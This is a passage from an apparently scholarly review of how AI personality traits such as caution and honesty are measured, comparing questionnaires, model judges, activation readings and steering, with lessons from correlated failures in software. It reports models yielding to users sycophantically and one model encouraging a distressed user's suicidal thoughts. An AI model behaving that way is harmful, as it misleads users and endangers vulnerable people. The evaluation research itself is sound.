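The two correlations involving the judges thus set a minimum for the third. For responsiveness, the minimum is .53 × .59, or .32 when calculated from the unrounded correlations, but the observed correlation is .18. Taken at face value, this means the judges and the self-reports share something that the human ratings lack. This may be an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which models could acquire in training and use both to describe themselves and to rate others. Length and formatting do not seem to be responsible, because the correlation between self-report and judges rose from .53 to .67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

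However, the shortfall of .14 is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from a shortfall of .36 to an excess of .07, so a single factor could still have produced these correlations. The difference between .53 and .18 is significant when tested directly (p = .04), but would not be after a correction for testing all five traits. An earlier version of the study rejected the single factor and reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it had averaged items without first reversing those that counted against the trait. Correcting this mistake removed both results.

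Whatever the reason for it, the .53 shows the risk of checking the questionnaire only against judges. It exceeds the usual minimum of .5 for two measures of one trait, so a developer who made only that check would probably have accepted the questionnaire as a measure of responsiveness, although it is a very poor guide to what people see in the same answers.

### Tidier answers after alignment training

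A language model's questionnaire answers can become more stable and coherent without predicting its behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire to six base models and to versions of them trained to follow instructions. The trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. When the researchers repeated the questions, the trained models' answers varied less on five of the six traits. The correlations between their traits were also more like those found in people. For example, higher self-regulation went with higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism, whereas the base models showed no link between self-regulation and neuroticism.

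Han and colleagues then gave 12 instruction-trained models several tasks from psychology. These included the Columbia Card Task, a test of how strongly the model associates social groups with good or bad words, questions that compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. For each combination of trait and task, they tested whether the self-report predicted the behavior and whether the link ran in the same direction as in people. About 24% of the links were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only one model, Qwen3 235B, was clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

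This is weaker evidence against self-reports than it may seem. If the self-reports had contained no information, about 5% of the links should have reached significance at the usual threshold. A self-report that predicts risk-taking in the opposite direction from the one seen in people would still be useful to a developer who knew about the reversal. The study does show that a developer can't rely on human research to know what a model's score implies. It leaves open whether training created the gap, because the base models did not do the tasks.

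### Asking about the task itself

The Big Five traits may be too broad to predict how a model behaves in a specific task. In people, broad traits rarely correlate more than .20 with a specific action, while the stated intention to perform an action correlates about .47 with performing it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, which shares several authors with the study by Han and colleagues, therefore asked 11 models about specific tasks. An item might read "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully" rather than "I see myself as someone who is cautious."

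The researchers ran each model under 54 conditions that differed in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The model filled in the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation in one version of the experiment, and in separate conversations in the other. The table gives the average correlations within models. The self-report is the model's stated intention for every task except honesty, where it is the model's attitude toward expressing calibrated confidence. The last column shows whether the behavior itself stayed the same when the questionnaire moved to another conversation.

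| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card task | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within the same conversation, specific questions predicted behavior far better than broad ones. On the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks, no Big Five trait correlated above .07 with behavior. Specific questions had a mean correlation of .40 across those tasks, which is about as well as people's intentions predict their behavior.

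For sycophancy, though, the questionnaire itself seems to have produced the agreement between self-reports and behavior. Its items described a policy, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just read about. When the questionnaire was moved to a separate conversation, the models still described themselves in much the same way (self-reports in the two versions correlated .59), but their behavior was unrelated to their behavior in the original version. Models in ordinary use have rarely filled in a questionnaire first, so the separate conversations better indicate what a developer can expect. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations.

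Honesty is the best case for self-report, since most of the correlation remained when the self-report and the task were in separate conversations. For implicit bias, the more a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, in both the same conversation and separate ones. A developer could use such a stable negative correlation for prediction, but it is the opposite of convergent validity. The card task, which comes closest to measuring caution, correlated weakly with self-report in the same conversation (.22) and more weakly in separate ones (.12), although the difference could be chance.

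### Why prompted personas agree better

The most favorable results come from models told to play a character. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, assigned Big Five personalities to 100 characters played by GPT-4o. Each character rated itself on 50 statements. Fifteen other characters, acting as its friends, relatives and coworkers, talked with it and then rated it on the same statements. The self-ratings correlated with the assigned personality at .93 to .97. The observers' average ratings correlated with it at about .85 for four traits and .55 for openness.

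Those self-ratings look nearly perfect, but less so when compared with ratings by people who read the conversations. For openness, the self-ratings correlated −.25 with the people's ratings, compared with .48 for the observers' ratings. For agreeableness, the figures were .63 and .85. The self-ratings did about as well as the observers on extraversion, but overall they seem to reflect the instruction rather than how the character came across. Huang and Hadfi collected only a small set of human ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain. They also found that adding observers helped until there were about five to seven. But every observer was GPT-4o, and averaging can't remove errors they all share.

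A larger study, *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), applied the 1959 tests to personas. It used 75 famous people and fictional characters, along with 200 anonymous users, each represented only by one conversation with a chatbot. Four models played each persona. They rated 18 statements about themselves, chose between fixed options in 30 everyday scenarios, and answered 18 open questions, which a judge scored. All three methods measured the same six narrow traits, such as assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination.

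The researchers applied the first three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria to every trait and every pair of methods. For the famous personas, 99% of the correlations between two measures of the same trait were significantly above zero. These correlations exceeded those between different traits measured by different methods in 79% of the tests, and those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three criteria were met in 68% of the tests for the famous personas, and in 75% and 63% for the two sets of anonymous users. Results varied widely by trait. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination met the third criterion in only 18% of its tests for the famous personas.

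Like Contreras, Zhang and colleagues paired statements to rate with scenarios to choose from. The two formats had average correlations of .69 to .80 across Zhang and colleagues' personas, but an average correlation of −.07 across Contreras's 25 models. The studies measured different traits, but their formats were so similar that the gap is probably mostly due to one study comparing personas and the other comparing models.

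A persona's description stays in the prompt, so the model reads the same text whichever method is used. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when the prompt stated traits taken from a fan community's votes, self-ratings correlated .95 with those votes. The correlation was about .30 when the prompt contained only material from the character's dialogue. No such text describes a model's default traits. Whatever makes a model guarded is spread through its parameters, and it may affect the model's answers to requests but not its answers to questions about guardedness.

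Personas also differ more than models do. A hot-tempered villain and a patient teacher are further apart than two commercial assistants trained to be polite. In Contreras's data, every model rejected a deferential description of itself, with scores between 1.01 and 1.98 on a five-point scale. This narrow range probably lowered the correlations for deference.

Personas played by one model also share that model's answering habits. If the model tends to avoid the ends of a scale, it probably does so for every persona, so the order of the personas hardly changes. But one model might avoid extreme ratings while another prefers the longest option in a scenario, which would scramble the order of the models from one format to the next.

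Self-ratings and scenario choices can agree about a persona even when the persona is inaccurate. When the models had only the dialogue, the two measures correlated at .81 for real people and .68 for fictional characters, even though self-ratings agreed poorly with the community's votes. The votes are a rough standard, since they cover only the five broad traits. Still, a model given a little dialogue appears to fill in the rest of the character similarly each time.

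The agreement also weakens when a task gives the model no reason to stay in character, unlike a scenario in which it has to say what the character would do. When Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but the models gave in to users about as often as before. Prompts for self-regulation raised self-ratings of that trait but had no reliable effect on the card task, in which the model only chooses how many cards to turn over. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports a similar result. With personas, self-reports were more stable from one conversation to another in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but the correlation with honest behavior fell from .53 to .38.

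### What a rule of agreement would reject

Developers usually care about a model's default traits, and the methods often disagree about those traits even before the model is trained on the scores. A rule that every method must agree before a model is credited with a trait therefore also rejects models that have it.

Contreras's figures for guardedness give an idea of the size of this cost. Suppose a developer wants guarded models and keeps only those in the upper half of the field on every method. Treat the human ratings as correct, and assume that all scores follow bell curves. Of the models that people place in the upper half, the share that a second method also places there is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the two methods and the arcsine is in radians. The results are:

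- If the judges must agree (r = .63), the rule rejects 28% of the models that people consider guarded.
- If the self-report must agree (r = −.14), it rejects 54%. A coin flip would reject 50%.
- If both must agree, it rejects 68%.

Models that pass the self-report requirement are no better than those that fail, because human raters find models that call themselves guarded to be, if anything, slightly less guarded. A looser cutoff would reject fewer good models but also accept more bad ones. Better questions might help, as they did for honesty, but the developer would have to show this for each trait and in separate conversations.

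The developer could instead require agreement only between methods that agreed before training. For guardedness, only human raters and judges agreed, but they score the same answers and could both miss the same fault. Self-report and the card task are less alike, but their correlation in separate conversations is only .12, so the developer could learn almost nothing about the model from a disagreement between them.

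## What activation readings add

A model's answers about its own caution poorly predict how many cards it will turn over, and a developer with only those two scores can't tell which to believe. An activation reading might settle the matter, because it doesn't require the model to describe itself. But researchers have to choose the direction along which they read, and that choice largely determines what the score measures.

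### Building a direction

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, built directions for four states that can change during a conversation: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Impulsivity is the closest to the opposite of caution. For each state they wrote two standing instructions. One told the model to be an impulsive assistant that favors snap judgments, and the other told it to be a planning-oriented assistant that thinks about risks before acting. The model answered the same 24 questions under each instruction, including one from a user who wants to change careers. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for one kind of answer from the average for the other, as in the recipe of Ma and colleagues. For caution, this amounts to:

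direction = average for planning answers − average for impulsive answers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the planning answers average (5, 3) and the impulsive ones average (2, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). If a new answer has activations of (4, 2), its projection onto that direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The planning average projects to 5.4 and the impulsive average to 0.4, so the new answer lies 72% of the way from the impulsive average to the planning average.

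Some technical details of this procedure can change the result. Martorell and Bianchi took their readings from the layer that best separated 40 short texts they had not used to build the direction. They also divided each number in the difference by its variance. In the Gemma models, one number varies so much that it can outweigh all the others. Without this step, the readings for the two kinds of text became indistinguishable, or even reversed, over whole ranges of layers. A developer who skipped it could get a caution score that rises as the model becomes more reckless.

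### Testing a direction by steering

A direction that separates two sets of texts may have no influence on what the model writes. Researchers therefore test it by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model is producing an answer:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

In the example, adding the direction at a strength of 2 changes the activation from (4, 2) to (5.2, 3.6) and raises the projection from 4 to 6. If the direction matters for caution, the answers should become more cautious when the researchers add it and bolder when they subtract it.

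The test is necessary because a feature can be active in texts that show a trait and still have little effect on the model's behavior when used for steering. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used a sparse autoencoder, a program that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that were active when a text described, for example, a conscientious reaction to a situation but not when it described a careless reaction to the same situation. One feature was active in 88% of the conscientious texts and 10% of the careless ones, but steering with it changed almost nothing. At every steering strength, the model wrote that it would remain calm and focused. A feature for extraversion separated its texts less cleanly, being active in 93% of the extraverted texts and 26% of the others, but steering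 with it changed the model's answers from kind and respectful to full of energy.

Steering can also appear to work because it damages the model. When Zhang, Wang and Su steered toward neuroticism with an ordinary difference of averages, the share of neurotic choices rose from 21% to 93%. But only 14% of the answers were still coherent and followed the instructions, so the 93% describes only a small fraction of the answers. Steering with the feature they selected raised the share to 44% and left 96% of the answers usable.

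Even a clean result does not identify a single correct direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of the initial training on text, and early ones could steer the finished chat model. But the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about .3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Readings along the earliest and final directions could therefore rank the same answers differently, although both would pass the steering test.

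### Stable scores, and what stability leaves open

The best-documented advantage of activation readings is that they change little when the prompts are reworded. Ma and colleagues repeated each measurement with ten sets of prompts. For extraversion in Qwen 2.5 7B, the standard deviation was 10.5 points on one questionnaire, 12.8 on another, 15.3 when a judge scored open answers, and 2.5 for the reading. The reading was the most stable method for every trait they tested, though sometimes by a small margin. For agreeableness in the same model, its standard deviation was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the judge.

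This is evidence of reliability but not of validity. For neuroticism in Llama 3 8B, the activation reading averaged 32 and the judge's score averaged 12. This 20-point gap is many times larger than the spread of either score, so the two methods disagree consistently. The study has no outside standard to show which is more accurate.

Zhang, Wang and Su checked whether their features depended on particular words by rewriting all the texts with different vocabulary and grammar. Before the rewriting, the conscientiousness feature was active in 316 more of the 500 conscientious texts than of the 500 opposite ones. Afterward, the difference was slightly larger, at 329. For the neuroticism feature, the difference fell from 274 to 151, so much of what it had detected was probably wording.

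Readings can also reveal changes during a conversation that a questionnaire given at the start would miss. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they found a direction by taking the average activations when it answered as its usual self and subtracting the average across the roles. Movement away from the usual end of this direction predicted harmful or bizarre behavior. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the usual end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Such responses became less common when the researchers kept the activations within their normal range along the direction. This evidence supports the reading more strongly than stability does, because it links the reading to the model's behavior.

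### What happens when someone asks

Martorell and Bianchi tested whether a model's ratings of its own state match the state found by activation readings. Their first results suggested a match, with the readings explaining up to 54% of the variance in a small Llama model's ratings and about 93% in a larger one's. Their revised study, which used more models and conversations, came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

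In the revised study, eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and added one question to the copy, such as how happy the model was right now from 0 to 9, while the original continued without it. Models tend to repeat the same few digits, so the researchers used the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They also adjusted for the turn number, so that shared drift over the conversation would not count as agreement.

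Researchers compared each of the model's ratings with two activation readings, one from its last ordinary answer before the rating question and one taken just as it was about to reply to that question. Where ratings and readings were linked at all, the earlier reading explained about 2% of the variance in the ratings (a correlation of about .14), and the later one explained 13.6% (about .37). Even the higher figure may overstate the link, because the later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating.

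Asking the question moved the reading by about three standard deviations compared with the same point in the undisturbed conversation, and a question that had nothing to do with feelings moved it about as far. Readings after the question also typically varied only a fifth as much across conversations as readings without it. A rating therefore describes, at best, a state that the question helped create.

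With four states and two methods, the data also allow a test of discriminant validity. A rating of wellbeing, for example, should correlate more strongly with the wellbeing reading than with the readings for interest, focus and impulsivity. Across eight models and four states, the rating correlated most strongly with its own reading in only 9 of 32 comparisons. Picking one of the four readings at random would give 8 on average. By Campbell and Fiske's second criterion, the ratings and readings clearly fail as measures of four separate states.

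The ratings seem to be more at fault than the readings. At any given turn, the ratings of different states had an average correlation of .23, compared with −.10 for the readings before the question and .02 after it. The models' ratings of themselves correlated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user's state (.27 to .38) as with their ratings of "the assistant" (.31 to .44). This suggests that a model asked about its mood partly rates the mood of the conversation. Larger models gave more distinct ratings for the four states, but those ratings did not match the corresponding readings any better.

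The readings also have weaknesses. They may track the feeling a text expresses rather than a state of the model. The steering test for impulsivity also failed in two of the eight models. Overall, steering changed the ratings as expected, which shows that the directions can influence what a model reports. But a direction can affect ratings under strong steering and still account for very little of their ordinary variation, so passing the steering test does not make it a good measure.

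For a developer, the result partly supports using activation readings, which can be taken from answers the model was giving anyway. Campbell co-wrote a 1966 book, *Unobtrusive Measures*, about how to study people without their reactions to being studied distorting the findings.

### Nine ways to build a direction for risk-taking

Each of the four states had one direction in every model. Kocielnik and colleagues instead built directions for a single trait, risk-taking, in nine ways, and tested how each direction affected behavior and self-reports in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behavior with the Columbia Card Task and a second game, in which the player pumps up a balloon to earn more but loses everything if it bursts. They measured self-reports with DOSPERT and a Big Five questionnaire scored for the personality profile associated with risk-taking in people.

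Earlier studies compared a questionnaire prompt with a task prompt, so a gap between the two scores could have come from the prompts. Here the researchers added the same direction at the same strength while the model answered a questionnaire and again while it played a game. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of random directions, and counted the effect only if the result exceeded 3.5. The nine constructions fall into four families, and the table gives the median effect for each.

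| What the direction was built from | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game | 6.2 | 33.4 (DOSPERT), 6.9 (Big Five) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from descriptions of people made the models describe themselves as greater risk-takers but did not make them take more risks. None of the 40 tests on behavior showed an effect above the threshold, and raising the strength eightfold did not change that. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 tests but hardly affected questionnaire answers.

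Task instructions seemed to shift both, but removing surface features left only 32% of their effect on behavior, and the remainder did not exceed the threshold at any strength. Directions built from choices kept 74% of their effect.

That makes choices look like the best basis for a caution reading, but a direction built from choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other. The direction thus seems to represent a way of playing one game more than a general willingness to take risks. It may not represent even that very well, because the researchers built it by comparing card layouts on which the model turned many cards with layouts on which it turned few. If the first group also had better odds, the direction partly reflects how safe the layout looks rather than how bold the model is at a given level of danger.

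Descriptions of people, by contrast, are too general. When the researchers removed everything the risk-taker directions shared with the Big Five profiles and the task instructions, the directions kept only 7% of their effect on self-report. A reading built from such descriptions may be hard to distinguish from a reading of overall personality.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that moved behavior with one that moved self-report:

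combined direction = (1 − w) × behavior direction + w × self-report direction

The weight w ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the combination moved both scores the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the sign of the self-report part moved the scores in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or as less cautious while taking fewer. If a single internal trait controlled both scores, moving them in opposite directions should have been difficult. It was somewhat harder than moving them together in Ministral 3 8B, which reached the contradictory state 29 percentage points less often than the consistent one, but no harder in Qwen 2.5 7B.

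These experiments test steering, so they do not directly show how readings along the nine directions would correlate in ordinary use. Training may also link the two scores more closely than steering does, since Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. But the results make it unwise to treat "the activation reading" as one method. A reading built from trait descriptions is probably close to self-report, so its agreement with a questionnaire would be evidence more of reliability than of validity. A reading built from choices in the card task is likewise close to a count of the cards. Adding either reading to a check therefore gives a developer less independent evidence than adding a separate method would.

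### Traits that share a direction

A caution reading should also differ from readings of other traits, but it may not. When Lu and colleagues built directions for 240 traits, one dimension stood out. It ran from traits that people expect of an AI assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. A direction that contrasts careful answers with reckless ones probably lies partly along this dimension. The caution score would then show something like a halo effect, rising whenever the model behaved more like a standard assistant.

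Some overlaps are harder to predict. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that the directions for "nervous" and "careless" are similar, probably because texts often describe anxious people as distracted. Readings could therefore fail to distinguish the two traits, even though nervousness might make a person more cautious and carelessness less so. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that trait directions can be correlated and that this complicates comparisons between traits. A developer can at least measure the problem by correlating the readings for caution, warmth and honesty with one another before using any of them.

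### Where judges come in

Most procedures for choosing an activation direction require a judge, although projecting activations onto the direction does not. A model told to be reckless may refuse or produce nonsense, so researchers usually discard unsuitable examples. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, score every example from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and kept only those that passed on both. They then used the same judge to decide whether steering had increased the trait. Its scores agreed closely with human ratings, and the researchers repeated the analysis with a second judge, but they did not check every trait equally thoroughly.

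Using the same judge to filter the examples and test the direction can hide a mistake. Suppose the judge gives credit to answers that merely claim to be careful. Many of the cautious examples that pass the filter will then contain such claims, and the direction will partly reflect those claims. Steering along it will produce more of them, which the judge will score as greater caution. The direction will pass its test, and later readings along it will agree with the judge's ratings even if the model has not become more careful.

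How much this matters depends on how good the judge is. Zhang, Wang and Su provide a rare direct comparison, in which a judge and three psychologists separately examined the effects of steering with each of 723 candidate features. The judge accepted 286 features and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. The psychologists therefore rejected 64% of the judge's choices, and the judge missed 25% of theirs. Agreement between the judge and the psychologists, corrected for chance, works out at about .31, whereas the psychologists' agreement with one another before they discussed the cases was .74. In the study's procedure, people review the features that the judge accepts, which can remove false positives but can't recover good features that the judge rejected.

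Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, studied two models and used one of them, gpt-oss-20b, to judge which of 53 traits the models showed by default and which appeared only under steering. They compared its judgments with GPT-4.1-mini's on answers from a third model and found similar patterns, but for only three traits. In a more independent check, a psychologist who had not seen the results marked 17 traits of clinicians as desirable or undesirable, and the labels matched the models' defaults for 16 of them. Either good training or a halo effect in the judge's scores would produce this pattern.

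The procedure can also fail for the traits that a developer most wants to monitor. When Zeng and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused, so they had no examples from which to build a direction and had to take one from a version of the model that had received further training. *PERSONA* reports a related problem with steering. The model already scored near the maximum on "dependable", which left little room for an increase, and "self-interested" barely responded even to strong steering. A failed steering test may therefore result from the model's safety training rather than a bad direction.

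Four of these studies relied on GPT-4.1-mini. Lu and colleagues used it to filter role-playing examples, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used it to filter examples and score the steering, Ma and colleagues used it to set the ends of their scale, and Zeng and colleagues used it as the standard for their judge. If it misjudges a trait, all four studies could share the error.

A developer can build a reading without a judge. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, a fixed rule sorted the card layouts by how many cards the model chose to turn over, and the researchers scored behavior from the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. But the resulting direction kept only 7% of its effect in another game. A reading that covers caution more broadly would need examples from many kinds of task, and someone or something would have to judge which of them show caution.

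## Independent errors and shared blind spots

Two methods are independent if their errors are unrelated among models with the same true level of the trait. Even methods as different as a questionnaire and a card game may not be independent. In a group of equally cautious models, some will look too cautious on the questionnaire and others too bold. If the ones that look too cautious also turn over fewer cards in the game than their caution warrants, the methods share an error, and their agreement makes both seem more accurate than they are. The models in this comparison have to be equally cautious because two good methods should give related scores whenever caution itself varies.

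In a software experiment of the early 1980s, programmers worked from specifications in three specification languages. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), described the independence of these specifications as "syntactic only" because one person had written all three. Much the same is true when a developer writes one paragraph about caution and then turns it into questionnaire items, a rubric, a scoring rule and a pair of contrasting instructions.

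### How two scores can agree without the trait

A simple model shows how much a shared error can contribute to agreement:

score = (a × trait) + (b × shared factor) + private error

The three parts are unrelated to one another, and the scores, the trait and the shared factor each have a variance of 1. Each method's private error is unrelated to everything else, so it adds nothing to the correlation between two methods. The trait adds a² and the shared factor adds b², so the correlation is a² + b².

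If two methods' scores each correlate .3 with the trait (a = .3) and .7 with a factor the methods share (b = .7), they correlate with each other at .09 + .49 = .58. That is above the usual minimum of .5 for two measures of one trait, but the trait contributes only .09 of it. Two much better methods, with a = .76 and no shared factor, would also correlate at .58, so a developer who sees only that correlation can't tell which case applies.

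Adding methods of the same kind doesn't help much. The average of four such scores correlates .36 with the trait, and adding more methods can't raise that above .39. If each method correlated just as weakly with the trait but the methods had no shared factor, the average of four would correlate .53 with the trait, and the correlation would keep rising as methods were added.

When the two methods depend on the shared factor to different degrees, it contributes b₁ × b₂, so the developer needs to remove it from only one method. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tried this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* with one likely factor, the pull toward answers that make a good impression. Nine models answered a Big Five questionnaire in the roles of 50 personas, first with instructions to be honest and separately with instructions to make the best possible impression.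 On ordinary rating items, the second instruction made the scores much more desirable. The researchers then paired statements about different traits that two other models had rated as almost equally desirable, and asked which statement was more accurate. The shift became much smaller, and the scores still largely matched the personalities written into the personas. The instructed shift shows how far desirability can move a score, but doesn't show how far it moves one when nobody asks for a good impression.

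### What the discriminant test can and cannot expose

Suppose that this pull affects caution, warmth and honesty equally, and that the three traits are unrelated. A questionnaire score for caution and a judge's rating of warmth then correlate at b², or .49. The two measures of caution correlate at .58, which is .09 higher. That difference is exactly the trait's contribution, so the relative validity that Campbell and Fiske recommended works perfectly in this case. Many of the measures that agreed in the persona study by Zhang and colleagues failed this requirement, so it can also screen out measures in practice.

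The test misses a factor that affects only one trait. Suppose everyone involved thinks of honesty as not saying false things and forgets about omissions. The questionnaire asks whether the model makes false statements, the rubric penalizes them, the scoring rule counts them, and the activation direction contrasts lies with true answers. All four methods will then rate a model as honest if it never says anything false but leaves out the side effects when a user asks about a drug.

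Despite this mistake, the matrix seems to show that the honesty measures work. Their scores correlate at .58 with one another and not at all with the scores for warmth or caution, so the margin is the full .58. A factor model would not reveal the mistake either, because its honesty factor would be whatever the honesty measures share and the other measures lack. To find the mistake, someone has to think of omissions and build a measure that counts them.

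### Passing four tests by mistake

A developer who uses the methods to screen models cares more about how often an unsuitable model passes than about correlations. If each of four methods passes 10% of the models that lack caution, and their errors are independent, then all four pass 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of these models, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a common fault makes all four methods pass 5% of unsuitable models, and that their other errors are independent. Each method still passes 10% of unsuitable models, so checking the methods one at a time would not reveal the common fault. But about 1 in 20 unsuitable models now passes all four, 500 times as many as if all the errors were independent. Almost all the benefit of the extra methods comes from the second one, which lowers the rate of false passes from 10% to 5.3%. The third and fourth lower it to 5.0%, and adding more methods with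 the same fault can't bring it below 5%.

The developer can look for a fault of this size by testing models known to lack the trait, such as models trained to be reckless. If none of 60 such models passes all four methods, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of passing all four is below 5%. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that when software must almost never fail, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently. They judged the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

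### Programs that fail together

Engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output, which works well if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran them all on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

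Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Copying probably doesn't explain this, because the students were told not to discuss the work and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

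Some students had made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form an angle and still lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

Programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated and sometimes lay in entirely different parts of the programs. The programs failed together because of what they had to compute for the inputs on which they failed. The critics blamed the students' working methods, but a group led by NASA found the same dependence between failures in 20 programs developed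 by a process close to the one the critics favored.

Difficult cases alone can therefore produce shared errors. Suppose that a fifth of the models that lack caution are hard to catch, perhaps because they are reckless only in rare situations. Each method passes half of these hard cases, as if by a separate coin flip, and catches all the other models that lack caution. Each method then passes 10% of the models that lack caution, as before. But 1 in 80 of them (.2 × .5⁴) will pass all four methods, even though the methods share no component.

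AI coding agents also share errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

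Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, because it removes errors that one program makes alone. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting doesn't remove errors that most of the voters share, and the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, just below the 429 failures at the 95th percentile of single programs.

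How programs differ also matters. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from .88 to .91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. For programs written by the same model, the share was below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the language or the prompt. By analogy, reformatting a questionnaire probably adds less than adding a method that works differently.

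### Does varied evidence confirm more?

Philosophers discuss the same problem in terms of the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than an equal amount of similar evidence. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) examined the thesis with probability theory in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*. In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) describes their model and the surprising exceptions to the thesis that it produced.

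In the probability model, a method either works and is always right, or is broken and answers at random. Suppose a method for detecting caution has a 20% chance of working, and a broken one returns "cautious" 20% of the time regardless of the language model being tested. For a cautious language model, the chance of a "cautious" result is .2 + .8 × .2 = .36. For an incautious one, it is .8 × .2 = .16. If two independent methods are used, both are (.36/.16)², or about 5.1, times as likely to return "cautious" for a cautious language model as for an incautious one.

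If a single method returns "cautious" twice, the chance of that is .2 + .8 × .2² = .232 when the model is cautious and .8 × .2² = .032 when it isn't, a ratio of 7.25. Repetition is the stronger evidence here because a broken method would rarely return "cautious" twice, so the second result suggests that the method works.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replied that bad sources are better described as biased than as random. Suppose that a broken method always gives the same answer, and that 20% of broken methods are stuck on "cautious". Asking one method twice gives a ratio of only .36/.16 = 2.25, because the second answer was certain to match the first. Two separate methods still give 5.1. This version fits language models better, because a judge that gives credit for claims of care will do so every time. Running it again will repeat the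 mistake and make it look like a stable result.

Most pairs of methods are partly independent, but even a small chance of a common fault noticeably lowers the ratio. If there is a 50% chance that two methods are fully dependent, so that either both work or both are broken in the same way, the ratio is about 2.6, only slightly above the 2.25 for a single method. If the chance is 10%, the ratio is 3.9.

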